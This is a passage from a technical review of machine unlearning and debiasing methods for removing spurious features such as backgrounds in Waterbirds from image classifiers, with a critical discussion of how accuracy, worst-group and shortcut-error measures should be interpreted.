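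Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD) shrinks weights without any further training. Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, measure the importance of each weight by the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix, which is in effect the average squared gradient over a set of images. Let *I*<sub>f</sub> be a weight's importance for the forget set and *I* its importance for all the training data. If *I*<sub>f</sub> > *α* · *I*, SSD multiplies the weight by

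*β* = min(*λ* · *I* / *I*<sub>f</sub>, 1)

With *α* = 10 and *λ* = 1, a weight that is 50 times as important for the forget set as for the whole training set shrinks to 2% of its value, while one that is five times as important stays the same. Once someone has computed *I*, the owner can discard the training data and keep only that list of numbers.

SSD works only if the forget set is small. The forget set is part of the training data, so if it makes up a share *q* of the images, *I*<sub>f</sub> can be at most 1/*q* times *I*. The 1,057 waterbirds on water are 22% of the Waterbirds training set, which limits the ratio to about 4.5. For all 4,555 aligned images, the limit is 1.05. With *α* = 10, SSD would not change any weights in either case. Foster and colleagues assume the forget set is a tiny fraction of the data, which is reasonable for deletion requests but not for a feature that appears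 in most images of a class.

### Why a set of images is the wrong target

*Model Sparsity Can Simplify Machine Unlearning* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that studies of unlearning mainly use two kinds of forget set, either all the images of one class or a random sample from every class. The water in Waterbirds is one part of 1,241 training images, each of which also shows a bird, so it fits neither kind. The algorithms above raise the error on whole images or shrink the weights that matter for them, and their rules do not separate the water from the bird.

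Kurmanji and colleagues list "removing biases" as a use of unlearning. For this use, they define success as the highest possible error on the forget set, because the labels there reflect unwanted behaviour. But "waterbird" is the right label for a waterbird on water, so a classifier that got all such images wrong would have failed at its task. Their experiments for this use tested forgetting either a whole class or part of one class (25 or 100 images), and none involved a spurious feature.

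*Bias-Aware Machine Unlearning* (Aylapuram, Elluru and Agarwal, 2025) treats removing a bias as forgetting a set of biased images. One experiment adds a small red patch to the corner of half the bird images in CIFAR-10 and uses those images as the forget set. This is an unusually favourable case because the patch appears nowhere else, so a network retrained on the remaining images cannot learn to link it to any class. Gradient ascent may have a different result. It raises the error on birds with the patch while the retain set preserves accuracy on birds without it, so the network may learn to treat the patch as evidence against "bird".

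In another experiment, on photographs of 200 bird species, the forget set contained birds that look small in the picture, because some species are mostly photographed from far away. Even exact retraining has a drawback here, because the new network was not trained on distant birds.

The paper tests gradient ascent with a retain term, which is NegGrad+ with *α* = 1, and two variants of other methods. The LoRA (low-rank adaptation) variant freezes each chosen weight matrix *W* and trains only an added product *AB* of two thin matrices to raise the error on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. At rank 8, a 512 × 512 matrix needs 8,192 trainable numbers instead of 262,144. The original weights remain, so removing the added matrices restores the biased classifier.

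The version of SCRUB used by Aylapuram and colleagues has a different teacher from the original, in which the student moves away from a model that has the bias. Here the teacher is a network retrained on the retain set alone, which doesn't have the bias, and the student learns to disagree with it on the forget set. This conflicts with their definition of successful unlearning, which is behaving like that retrained network. This version also requires full retraining before it can start, which approximate unlearning is meant to avoid.

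### Replacing the forget set with a loss

Lu and Ji keep the mechanisms of four algorithms but replace the forget set with what they call a class-conditional association objective. They aim to make the spurious feature unpredictable from the representation *h* within each class while keeping the classifier accurate at predicting the class.

Bird type and background are correlated in the training set, so a loss applied across both classes would also penalise the model for recognising the bird. The loss is therefore applied within one class. Anders and colleagues compare images within one class for the same reason when they estimate a concept direction.

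Each adapted algorithm uses this loss at a different point:

- A-NegGrad+ puts it in place of the error on the forget set.
- A-SCRUB still trains the student to agree with the teacher, but the association loss takes over the role of the disagreement term.
- A-SalUn uses the gradient of the association loss to select the weights that it will update.
- A-SSD measures how important each weight is for the association direction, instead of for a forget set, and then dampens weights as before.

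All four need labels for both the class and the spurious feature. The paper describes the loss in words but gives no formula, and some formulas would not remove the feature. If the loss only rewarded wrong predictions by a fixed background predictor, the network could swap its representations of water and land, and a newly trained predictor could identify the background as easily as before. The loss would have to push every predictor towards chance, including one trained afterwards.

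Lu and Ji also write that the loss suppresses predictability from "frozen features", so it is unclear whether the layers that compute *h* changed much. If those layers were fixed, no loss could have made the background harder to predict from *h*. Either way, the loss did not achieve its stated aim on Waterbirds. Within a single class, a linear probe still predicted the background with 84.6% accuracy on average across the four variants and three debiasing methods, almost the same as for the ordinary network.

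### Correcting the feature in the training data

Another approach is to ask how the weights would differ if the training data had lacked the feature. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, estimate this without retraining. Let *Z* be the affected training examples and *Z̃* the same examples with the feature corrected. The simpler of their two updates changes the weights by

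Δ*θ* = −*τ* (Σ ∇*L*(*z̃*) − Σ ∇*L*(*z*))

where *τ* is a step size and the sums run over the corrected and original examples. The weights take a step towards fitting the corrected examples and a step away from fitting the originals. A more precise version replaces *τ* with the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which sets the size of the step for each direction. For models with a strictly convex loss, such as logistic regression, the paper proves under further conditions that this version comes close to retraining on corrected data. Deep networks have no such guarantee.

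This approach addresses a weakness of unlearning by deletion. A common way to reduce retraining after a deletion is to split the training data into parts, called shards, and train a separate model on each, so that a deletion affects only one model. Warnecke and colleagues calculate that with 20 shards, changing as few as 150 examples is enough to affect them all. Every image in Waterbirds has a background, so correcting the backgrounds would mean retraining every model.

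Removing a feature from tabular data is simple. A word in a spam filter has its own column, and for models that begin with a weighted sum of their inputs, setting that column to zero is equivalent to deleting it. Water in a photograph has no such column because it covers different pixels in each picture. The paper's only experiment on images corrected wrong labels, not a visual feature.

The update would still work with any pair of images if someone could supply the same bird without the water. For example, a head might have one input for water and one for shape, with *h* = (1, 1) and *p* = 0.99 for a waterbird on water, and *h* = (0, 1) and *p* = 0.8 once the water is removed. The simpler update then changes the "waterbird" weights by *τ* · (−0.01, 0.19). The weight for shape rises 19 times as much as the weight for water falls, because the network already fits the original image so well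 that there is little to undo. The update therefore mostly strengthens the core feature on well-learned images.

Fast Model Debiasing, which Aylapuram and colleagues also tested, applies a similar idea to images. It uses a small set of counterfactual images, in which the spurious feature is altered, to compute a correction to the weights. For the red patch, they made these images by masking the patch. They did not test the method on a smile detector trained on CelebA, where the spurious feature was gender, because they had no easy way to make such images.

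### Training a network to remove the feature from images

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Forget Too Much*, train a network to do the editing. When the training images have labels for the feature, their method uses a remover, which turns an image *x* into a filtered image *x̂*, and an adversary, which tries to detect the feature in *x̂*. The remover minimises

*β* |*x* − *x̂*| + *L*<sub>M</sub>(*x̂*) − *λ* *L*<sub>C</sub>(*x̂*)

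The first term keeps the image similar to the original, the second keeps the classifier's error low, and the third raises the adversary's error. The method alternates between training the remover and fine-tuning the classifier on filtered images. In one experiment, the classifier detected baldness in CelebA portraits, and the feature to forget was an open mouth.

The published algorithm trains the adversary, which detects the feature, once at the start and then keeps it fixed. The remover therefore only has to fool that one detector, which it might do without deleting the feature. The detector's accuracy is also one of the paper's measures of success.

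Fine-tuning may also leave some of the relevant weights unchanged. If a neuron for open mouths outputs zero on every filtered image, the weights that connect it to the head have a gradient of zero, so the classifier could still respond to an open mouth in an unfiltered image. Xu and colleagues rely on networks losing old knowledge during fine-tuning, but Kurmanji and colleagues found that fine-tuning on the retain set alone is a poor way to make a network forget.

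Without labels, the method trains a separate identifier network whose filters in one late layer form groups, each responding to a different visual pattern. The user must recognise which group detects the unwanted feature, such as mouths. The method then enlarges that group's activation map to the size of the image, deletes every pixel where the map is not zero, and fine-tunes the classifier on the result. This version handles only objects and parts of objects, not scenes, textures and colours, which the paper classes as lacking clear outlines. It therefore cannot remove the backgrounds in Waterbirds.

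### Learning from a model that takes the shortcut

*UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (Mitchell, Martínez del Rincón and McLaughlin, 2024) describes a method that trains two classifiers side by side on the same images, without a forget set or edited images. The student trains in the ordinary way and is expected to pick up the spurious feature. The teacher learns the same task but avoids whatever the student relies on. This reverses the usual roles, because the teacher learns from the student's mistakes.

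The method identifies what each model relies on by its saliency map *g*, the gradient of the model's output with respect to its input. The teacher minimises

*λ* · (classification error) + (1 − *λ*) · ‖*N*(−*g*<sub>student</sub>) − *N*(*g*<sub>teacher</sub>)‖²

where *N* scales a map so that its largest entry has size 1. The second term is smallest when the teacher's map is the exact opposite of the student's.

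In practice, Mitchell and colleagues freeze the earlier layers of a pretrained network and train only the head. The saliency map then reduces to the head's weights for the class. If the student's weights for "waterbird" are 2 for water and 1 for shape, the second term pulls the teacher's scaled weights towards −1 and −0.5. It therefore pushes against the bird's shape too, half as strongly as against the water. Minimizing the classification error has to restore the shape without restoring the water, and only the 240 conflicting images in Waterbirds distinguish the two.

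The paper explicitly assumes that shortcuts are easier to learn than the task. The method should work best when the student learns little besides the shortcut. It is doubtful that this happens on Waterbirds, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that an ordinary pretrained network also recognises the birds well. The method also trains a new classifier instead of repairing an existing one, so it is unlearning only in a loose sense.

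### The debiasing methods used as yardsticks

Comparisons of unlearning methods usually include three methods that make no claim to unlearn anything. GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, comes from the same paper by Sagawa and colleagues that introduced Waterbirds. It minimises the error of the worst group instead of the average error:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> *L*<sub>g</sub>

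where *L*<sub>g</sub> is the average error in group *g*. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training images, so ordinary training can largely ignore them, but GroupDRO cannot as long as they are the worst group. The method needs a group label for every training image. It also needs strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Otherwise the network can memorise all the training images, and once the error is near zero in every group, the worst group no longer stands out.

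Just Train Twice (JTT) uses a network's errors in place of group labels. It trains one network for a few passes, then trains a second with more weight on the images the first misclassified. These errors are only a rough guide to which images are conflicting. After one pass, the Waterbirds network of Sagawa and colleagues misclassified about 660 training images, of which at most 240 could have been conflicting. If JTT had stopped training its first network at that point, most of the images with extra weight would have been aligned. Some of that extra weight may still help, because waterbirds of any kind are scarce in the training set.

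Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, keeps the trained network's representation *h* and retrains only the head, using a small set of images in which the spurious feature is not correlated with the class. A two-class head in a ResNet-50 has 4,098 parameters, compared with more than 20 million in the whole network, so a few hundred balanced images may be enough. Because DFR changes only how the head uses *h*, it cannot recover the core feature if *h* lacks it, as with the hardest Dominoes images.

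The methods differ in what a user must have available and in how much of the network they change:

| Method | Labels for the spurious feature | Data and training | Part of the network changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | to choose the forget set | further training on the forget set | all weights |
| NegGrad+ and SCRUB | to choose the forget set | further training on the forget and retain sets | all weights |
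| Random labels | to choose the forget set | further training on relabelled images | all weights |
| SalUn | to choose the forget set | further training on the forget and retain sets | about half the weights |
| SSD | to choose the forget set | training data once; no further training | weights far more important to the forget set |
| "A-" variants in Lu and Ji | yes, with class labels | same mechanisms as the originals | depends on the original algorithm |
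| Influence updates in Warnecke and colleagues | to find the affected examples | original and corrected examples; no retraining | potentially all weights |
| LoRA in Aylapuram and colleagues | to choose the forget set | further training on the forget and retain sets | added matrices only |
| Fast Model Debiasing | to make altered images | a small set of altered images | head or more, depending on the experiment |
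| Feature unlearning in Xu and colleagues | optional; otherwise a person picks a filter group | original images; trains extra networks, then fine-tunes | all weights |
| UnLearning from Experience | for tuning only | trains two classifiers | head, in practice |
| GroupDRO | for every training image | full training | all weights |
| JTT | for tuning only | full training, after a short first run | all weights |
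| DFR | for the balanced set | trains a new head | head |

Needing group labels only for tuning can still be a demanding requirement. Mitchell and colleagues chose the learning rate, regularisation strength and *λ* by worst-group accuracy on validation images, which requires knowing each image's group. Lu and Ji used the same measure to choose which saved version of each network to test. Every method in their comparison therefore had the help of group labels, including JTT, which trains without them.

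## What does a change in accuracy show?

If a classifier stops using the background to tell birds apart, its accuracy should fall on aligned images, where the background matches the bird's class, and rise on conflicting images, where the background matches a different class. In Hakemi and colleagues' seagull example, the classifier may now miss a distant gull that it used to recognise by the sea beneath it.

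The classifier should also stop assigning images of other classes to the class associated with the feature when they show that feature. In Waterbirds, these images are the landbirds on water, which already count as conflicting images. Such errors are harder to anticipate with a thousand classes. According to *Spurious Features Everywhere*, ImageNet classifiers label many fountains as fireboats because water jets are more common in the training images of fireboats.

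Overall accuracy combines all these changes, so it depends on the mix of images. The table below shows invented accuracies for a classifier before and after two edits, weighted by the real group sizes in Waterbirds. Edit A removes nearly all reliance on the background. Edit B leaves that reliance in place and only makes the classifier more likely to predict "waterbird".

| | Before | Edit A | Edit B |
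|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land (aligned) | 99% | 97% | 95% |
| Waterbirds on water (aligned) | 95% | 89% | 97% |
| Landbirds on water (conflicting) | 75% | 96% | 68% |
| Waterbirds on land (conflicting) | 60% | 88% | 72% |
| Overall accuracy, training mix | 96.7% | 95.1% | 94.1% |
| Overall accuracy, test mix | 84.9% | 94.7% | 82.2% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 60% | 88% | 68% |
| Gap to overall accuracy, test mix | 24.9 points | 6.7 points | 14.2 points |
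| Shortcut error rate, test mix | 28.3% | 5.8% | 31.1% |

With the training set's mix of images, edit A lowers overall accuracy, although it raises accuracy by 21 and 28 points in the two conflicting groups. Aligned images make up 95% of that mix, so small losses on them outweigh large gains on conflicting images. Edit B ends up only one point lower. In the test set, where half the images are conflicting, edit A raises overall accuracy by almost ten points.

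### Worst group, gap and shortcut errors

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

WGA = min<sub>*g*</sub> Acc(*g*)

Worst-group accuracy rises by 28 points under edit A, as it should. It also rises by 8 points under edit B, although that classifier still relies on the background. Its worst group has merely changed from waterbirds on land to landbirds on water.

The gap is the average accuracy minus the worst-group accuracy. It shrinks whenever the average falls further than the worst group, so a classifier that guesses at random on every image has almost no gap. Its size also depends on how much weight each group gets in the average. Before the edit, the gap in the table is 24.9 points with the test mix but would be 36.7 points with the training mix. Gaps from two papers are comparable only if both papers weight the groups the same way.

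The shortcut error rate, as Lu and Ji define it, covers only conflicting images:

shortcut error rate = (conflicting images assigned to the class the feature points to) / (all conflicting images)

With several classes, this rate separates shortcut errors from other mistakes. If water is correlated with the class "duck", a pigeon on water counts as a shortcut error when the classifier labels it a duck, but not when it labels it a crow. With two classes there is only one wrong answer, so the rate equals the error rate on the pooled conflicting images.

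Pooling gives the larger group more weight. Landbirds on water make up 78% of the conflicting test images in Waterbirds, so a 30-point accuracy gain for waterbirds on land lowers the shortcut error rate by less than 7 points. In CelebA, the imbalance is large enough to reverse the conclusion about whether a method helped. In Lu and Ji's results, balanced retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 36.7% to 80.6%, but the shortcut error rate also rose, from 13.6% to 15.3%.

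Lu and Ji tested eight alternatives to ordinary training. All eight raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA by at least 20 points, but only JTT lowered the shortcut error rate. The likely reason is that non-blond women make up 98% of the conflicting training images. If the test mix is similar, a network that predicts "blond" more often correctly classifies a much larger share of the few blond men but misclassifies some of the many non-blond women. Averaging the two conflicting groups' error rates with equal weight would avoid this problem.

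The two measures can also be checked against each other. With two classes, the pooled error rate cannot be higher than the error rate of the worst group, so the shortcut error rate cannot exceed 100% minus worst-group accuracy. Lu and Ji's figures for JTT on SpuCoDogs exceed this limit. They report a worst-group accuracy of 83.0%, which limits the shortcut error rate to 17.0%, but they report a shortcut error rate of 31.7%. At least one of these figures must be wrong, unless they come from different images or different networks.

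Even when the worst-group accuracy and the shortcut error rate are consistent, they may not identify the worst group. Balanced retraining on Waterbirds, for example, has a worst-group accuracy of 50.3% and a shortcut error rate of 17.3%. If Lu and Ji used the standard test set, the worst group was probably not landbirds on water, because errors on half of those 2,255 images would push the shortcut error rate above 38%. It could be waterbirds on land, in which case the background may still be misleading the network. It could also be an aligned group, where a misleading background cannot be the cause. Publishing the accuracy of all four groups would show which one was worst.

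### Changing the feature in a single image

Another weakness of comparing groups is that their images differ in more than the spurious feature. A stricter test gives the classifier the same image with and without the feature and measures the flip rate, which is the share of images whose predicted class changes.

Lu and Ji's date-stamp experiment provides such pairs, but their shortcut measure uses only the stamped images. It is the share of stamped non-melanoma images that the classifier labels as melanoma, which includes images it would mislabel even without the stamp. If a classifier labels 12% of these images as melanoma without the stamp and 20% with it, the measure is 20%, but the stamp accounts for a net increase of only 8 percentage points.

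The direction of the flips matters too. In this example, 10% of the images might flip to melanoma and 2% away from it. The flip rate would be 12%, although the net change is still 8 points. A learned link would not produce flips away from melanoma, so they give a rough idea of how often the added pixels disturb the classifier for other reasons.

Adding a date stamp to an image is easy, but erasing a feature means putting something else in its place. Gu, Ong and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Ferrari* by covering the mouths in CelebA portraits. Accuracy was 95.9% on the original images, 75.5% with Gaussian noise over the mouth, and 68.4% with black pixels over it. Both fillings hide the mouth, so the 7-point difference between them must come from the filling itself. If a prediction changes after a feature is erased, the patch may likewise be the cause. Waterbirds is easier to test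 because its images are composites, so a researcher can paste the same bird onto another background.

Gu and colleagues work on federated learning, in which several data owners train one network without pooling their data. An owner who wants the network to unlearn a feature cannot retrain it on everyone's images and compare the two. They therefore propose a measure that needs only the owner's own data, called feature sensitivity:

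*s* = E[ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* + *δ*)‖ / ‖*δ*‖ ]

Here *f*(*x*) is the classifier's output for image *x*, *δ* is random noise added only to the pixels that show the feature, and E is the average over many draws of the noise. Gu and colleagues used 20 draws per image. If noise of size 2 changes the class scores from (3, 1) to (2.9, 1.1), the output has moved by 0.14 and the sensitivity is 0.14/2 = 0.07. For the mouth in CelebA, they measured a sensitivity of 0.96 in the original network, 0.07 in a network retrained without the mouth, and 0.09 after their edit.

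Unlike a flip rate, sensitivity captures changes too small to flip a prediction, but it does not show which class benefits. If *f* gives class scores, sensitivity also depends on their scale, since doubling every score doubles *s* without changing any prediction. Noise is also a poor substitute for real variation in a feature, because a network might ignore speckles on a mouth but still respond to whether the mouth is open.

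The low value of *s* after the edit is also weak evidence that the network ignores mouths, because Gu and colleagues' method works by minimising *s*. The low value shows that the optimisation succeeded, but a different test is needed to show that the network ignores mouths. Gu and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the feature from the network with model inversion attacks, which recover training data from a trained model.

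For biased features, their criterion was instead that accuracy should be similar on one owner's biased data and the other owners' unbiased data. Like the gap, this criterion can be met by a classifier that does equally badly on both.

### Images of the feature alone

Some errors never show up in an ordinary test set. A classifier may call every empty bird feeder a hummingbird without losing any accuracy on ImageNet, because every ImageNet test image is supposed to show an object from one of the dataset's classes. *Spurious Features Everywhere* calls this error a spurious class extension, since the classifier extends the class to images that do not belong to it.

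To catch such errors, the researchers built Spurious ImageNet, the set of feature-only photographs on which they tested SpuFix. They started from OpenImages, a collection of nine million photographs, and ranked the candidates by how strongly they activated the spurious component. They kept only photographs that at least two of four classifiers assigned to the associated class. Two people then had to agree that each photograph showed the feature but not the object.

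Every photograph in Spurious ImageNet had to fool two classifiers, so the error rate on this dataset does not estimate how often a network mislabels feeders in general. The selection can also make an edit to one of the four classifiers used to choose the photographs look more effective than it is. That classifier's original errors helped decide which photographs were included, so almost any change to its weights, even a random one, would probably correct some of those errors. The researchers first tested SpuFix on one of these four classifiers, so their separate check on 30 unfiltered photographs is important.

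AUC, the paper's measure of how well a network separates these photographs from real images of the class, can miss such errors. A network that does not depend on the feature should score 1, but one that does depend on it can also score 1. If every feeder gets a hummingbird probability of 0.6 and every hummingbird gets 0.9, the AUC is 1, but the network still labels every feeder a hummingbird. Detecting these errors also requires the share of these photographs that the network assigns to the class.

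With two classes, the test needs a different measure. A Waterbirds classifier shown an empty lake has to predict "waterbird" or "landbird", and neither is correct. The test can instead compare how often the classifier predicts "waterbird" for empty lakes and for empty forests. If it does not link the background to a class, the two rates should be about equal.

### Measuring dependence before the edit

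Accuracy after an edit means little without the accuracy before it. On Waterbirds, ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 11.8% in Lu and Ji's experiments, 60.0% in Sagawa and colleagues' experiments, and 73.8% on Kirichenko and colleagues' rebuilt version of the data. An edited network that reached 80% would have gained about 68 points over the lowest of these baselines but only about 6 over the highest.

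The choice of network also affects the score. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, a ConvNeXt-L trained only on the 1,000 ImageNet classes had a mean AUC of 0.803. A ConvNeXt-L pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, which includes some of the spurious features, such as flags and bird feeders, as classes, reached 0.910. This difference is much larger than SpuFix's effect on either network.

A normalised score takes the starting point into account:

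*S* = (*A*<sub>edited</sub> − *A*<sub>biased</sub>) / (*A*<sub>ideal</sub> − *A*<sub>biased</sub>)

where *A* is the accuracy of the edited classifier, the original biased one, and one trained on data without the spurious correlation. A score of 0 means that the edit achieved nothing, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap to the ideal.

This score is common in research on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a representation into many components, only a few of which are active at a time. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) used it on language models in *AbsTopK*. For one data set, they trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only texts about male professors and female nurses. They then switched off selected components and tested whether the classifier still relied on gender. Across four language models and three kinds of autoencoder, the scores ranged from 0.14 to 0.35, so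 switching off components closed about a third of the gap at best.

The score becomes unstable if the biased classifier barely uses the feature, because the denominator is then close to zero. Suppose the biased classifier has an accuracy of 90%, the ideal one 91% and the edited one 90.5%. The score is 0.5, but an error of one percentage point in the edited accuracy would change it to −0.5 or 1.5.

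Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*. They planned a Waterbirds test for three large vision models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP. They would train a simple classifier on each model's representations, expecting it to learn the link between bird and background, and then remove the components responsible for that link. But the models did not seem to pick up the link, which left the score "noisy and uninformative", so they dropped the test. If they had reported only high accuracy after the edit, readers could have mistaken it for successful unlearning.

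The score also depends on the choice of measure and ideal. With balanced retraining as the ideal, retraining only the head (DFR) scores 1.8 on Waterbirds by Lu and Ji's worst-group accuracy, but 1.0 by their shortcut error rate. A score well above 1 means the chosen ideal was not the best achievable result. On CelebA, the shortcut error rate gives no meaningful score because it was higher after balanced retraining than before.

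### How much of the change could be chance?

Groups that matter most for spurious features are often small, so their measured accuracy is imprecise. If a classifier gets a share *p* of *n* test images right, the 95% interval is approximately

*p* ± 1.96 · √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

When a classifier is 80% accurate on the 642 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds test set, the 95% confidence interval is 3.1 points either way. At the same accuracy, it is 5.5 points either way for the 201 test cats in MetaShift and 7.8 points for a group of 100 images.

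Testing the classifier on the same images before and after the edit can give a more precise comparison, but only if the researcher counts the images whose classification changed. Suppose an edit corrects 60 of the 642 waterbirds on land but introduces errors on 40 others. The gain is 3.1 points, with an interval of 3.0 points either way, which is barely distinguishable from chance. If the edit instead corrects 25 and introduces 5 errors, the gain is the same, but the interval narrows to 1.7 points either way.

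Repeating the training does not remove this uncertainty. Lu and Ji report that DFR's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds averaged 81.3% over five runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The standard deviation measures how much the result varies between runs. If all five runs are tested on the same images, an unusually hard set of waterbirds lowers all five results, and averaging them does not correct for it.

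Taking the minimum over groups biases the result downward. When several groups have similar true accuracies, the lowest measured accuracy tends to come from a group that happened to get hard images. If two groups of 642 images each have a true accuracy of 80%, the lower measured accuracy averages 79.1%. With four groups of 100 images each, the lowest averages about 76%.

This bias is small when one group's accuracy is clearly the lowest, as is typical before an edit. A good edit should make the groups' accuracies nearly equal, which increases the bias, so worst-group accuracy tends to understate the gain.

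Tuning on worst-group accuracy has the opposite effect and inflates the measured accuracy. A researcher who tries many settings and keeps the best will tend to pick one that scored well on the validation images partly by chance. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 80% in a validation group of 100 images. If their errors were independent, the best would score about 87% on average. In practice the excess is smaller, because models trained with different settings make many of the same mistakes on the same images.

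Lu and Ji report results on separate test images, so their published figures don't include this excess. The choice of settings is still noisy, and tuning a method with more settings gives more chances to find a good combination. A fair comparison therefore gives every method a similar number of trials.

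## How can removal be told apart from ordinary confusion?

Accuracy on aligned images usually falls after a successful edit, but several kinds of failure lower it too. The edit may have damaged the whole network, or only its ability to recognise one class. It may also have caused reversal, where the feature now counts against the class it used to support.

An invented example shows how to separate these outcomes. Suppose a photo agency puts a tag in the corner of most of its boat pictures, and a classifier learns to link the tag with boats. The table gives the share of images the classifier calls "boat" before and after each of three edits.

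| | Boats with tag | Boats without tag | Other objects with tag | Other objects without tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 98% | 60% | 40% | 2% |
| Removal | 80% | 80% | 3% | 2% |
| Class damage | 80% | 42% | 24% | 1% |
| Reversal | 80% | 92% | 0% | 4% |

Removal, class damage and reversal all lower accuracy on tagged boats from 98% to 80%. Overall accuracy on boats is hardly more informative. If nine in ten test boats have the tag, overall accuracy falls from 94% to 80% after removal, 76% after class damage and 81% after reversal.

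Comparing images with and without the tag distinguishes the edits. Before the edit, the tag raises the share of images classified as "boat" by 38 percentage points, both for boats and for other objects. After removal, the increase is 0 points for boats and 1 point for other objects. After class damage, it is still 38 points for boats but falls to 23 for other objects. After reversal, the tag lowers the share by 12 points for boats and 4 points for other objects.

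Removal also raises accuracy on untagged boats from 60% to 80%. When nearly every boat in the training set has a tag, a missing tag counts as evidence against "boat" until the link is removed. Class damage would not normally cause such a gain, but reversal causes an even larger one, so higher accuracy on conflicting images is not enough to prove removal.

Partial reductions are harder to interpret because they depend on whether the effect is measured in percentage points or as a change in odds. Among other objects, class damage shrinks the effect of the tag from 38 points to 23, but the tag still multiplies the odds of "boat" by about 31, down from 33. Among boats, the effect stays at 38 points, while the odds multiplier falls from 33 to 6. The two scales always agree on the direction of the effect and on whether it is zero. A zero effect is a good result only if the classifier still recognises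 boats, since a classifier that never predicts "boat" also has a zero effect.

### Damage to the whole network

General damage lowers accuracy on every class. If an edit makes a ten-class classifier guess at random on a fifth of all images, the four shares in the table become roughly 80%, 50%, 34% and 4%, and the tag still adds about 30 points.

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, tested several methods for forgetting one of five CIFAR-10 classes. Two older methods, Amnesiac Unlearning and LCODEC, reduced accuracy on that class's test images from 97.3% to 21.6% and 20.2%, respectively. But they also raised the error across all five classes from 16.3% to 74.3% and 80.3%. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy on each class and an overall error of 80%, so both methods left the classifier performing close to chance. A network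 retrained without the class had an error of 32.5%, of which 20 points came from misclassifying every image of the deleted class.

Choi and Na (2025), in *Distribution-Level Feature Distancing for Machine Unlearning*, describe a milder form of damage that they call correlation collapse. When a method raises the error on images of certain people, it also weakens features that the classifier needs for everyone else. Hair length, for example, helps to identify a person but also to classify gender. In their experiments, gradient ascent reduced test accuracy only from 63.3% to 62.8% on a classifier with eight age groups, but from 90.2% to 17.3% on one with two genders.

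### Accuracy below chance

The gender result, 17.3% accuracy, is too low to be explained by lost information alone. If the network could no longer classify faces and answered at random, it would be right about half the time. Swapping each of its answers would give 82.7% accuracy, so it may have retained most of the information and reversed its output. Alternatively, it may have given the same answer for every face in a test set where that answer was rarely correct.

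A confusion matrix, which counts how often images of each true class receive each prediction, would show whether the network had reversed the labels or given every image the same one. After a reversal, most women would be classified as men and most men as women. If every image got the same label, one of the two prediction columns would be empty.

The same problem affects the digit experiment that Hakemi and colleagues used to test Fictitious Class Removal. They trained a network to sort handwritten digits into even and odd, then treated each digit as a fictitious class and tried to remove it at neutralisation rates from 0 to 100%. They judged an edit better if the network was then less accurate on the removed digit and more accurate on the rest.

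When a network has only two possible answers, accuracy far below 50% on the removed digit shows a systematic error. For example, if an edit reduces accuracy on the digit 4 to 5%, the network calls 95% of 4s odd, so it still responds to them consistently but with the wrong answer. Reversal is a likely cause at high rates, because the method's formula gives the edited weight the opposite sign. Hakemi and colleagues preferred their full score for choosing connections partly because it led to lower accuracy on the removed digits, but below 50%, lower accuracy is no longer evidence of more complete removal.

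Hakemi and colleagues report that the edit removed every digit except 3, where accuracy stayed too high. They suggest that 3 has no high-level features of its own because 8 contains all of them. If so, no neuron would respond to 3 alone, and editing one weight could not single it out.

### Where the errors should go

A network trained without a class tends to assign examples of that class to similar classes rather than spreading them evenly among the others. In *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting*, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without any automobiles, and it classified most automobile images as trucks. *Deep Unlearning* (2023) illustrates the same effect with four clusters of points in a plane, one in each quadrant. Retraining without one cluster divided its region between the nearest remaining classes, and the paper's forgetting method produced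 nearly the same boundary.

This makes the digit experiment harder to interpret. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that 3 was the nearest class to 8 for networks trained without 8s. Since 8 is even and 3 is odd, an even-odd network that had never seen an 8 might call most 8s odd, and its accuracy on them would be far below 50% without any reversal. A 3 also resembles a 5 and a 9, which are both odd. A network could therefore lose everything specific to 3s and still classify most of them correctly, so unlearning may have succeeded on digit 3 despite appearing to fail.

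One could train an even-odd network without the removed digit and use its accuracy on that digit as the reference. If this reference network got 30% of 8s right and the edited network got 5%, the edit would have done more than remove knowledge of 8s. Training ten such networks on small images of digits would take little compute.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues compare errors using the network's score for the remaining class nearest to the deleted one. When the deleted class is automobile, the nearest is truck. They fit a simple classifier that decides from an image's truck score whether it shows a truck, then count how many automobiles it labels as trucks. In networks retrained without automobiles, 90.1% of automobiles were labeled as trucks, compared with only 9.7% after SCRUB and 6.5% after SalUn. Both methods reduced accuracy on deleted CIFAR-10 classes to zero, but the edited networks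 still scored automobiles differently from networks retrained without that class.

The expected errors can also be estimated without retraining. The simplest estimate sets the probability of the deleted class to zero and scales up the others. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that this gives too little probability to similar classes, so they use

*q*(*y*) ∝ *p*(*y*) · exp(*β* *s*<sub>y</sub>)

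where *p*(*y*) is the original probability of a remaining class *y*, *s*<sub>y</sub> is its similarity to the deleted class, and *β* sets the strength of the correction. They measure similarity by the cosine between the two classes' weights in the head, with *β* = 10. Suppose the original network gives an automobile probabilities of 0.06 for "truck" and 0.04 for "ship", and ignore all other classes. Simple scaling gives 0.6 and 0.4. With similarities of 0.3 and 0.1, the correction raises "truck" to 0.92.

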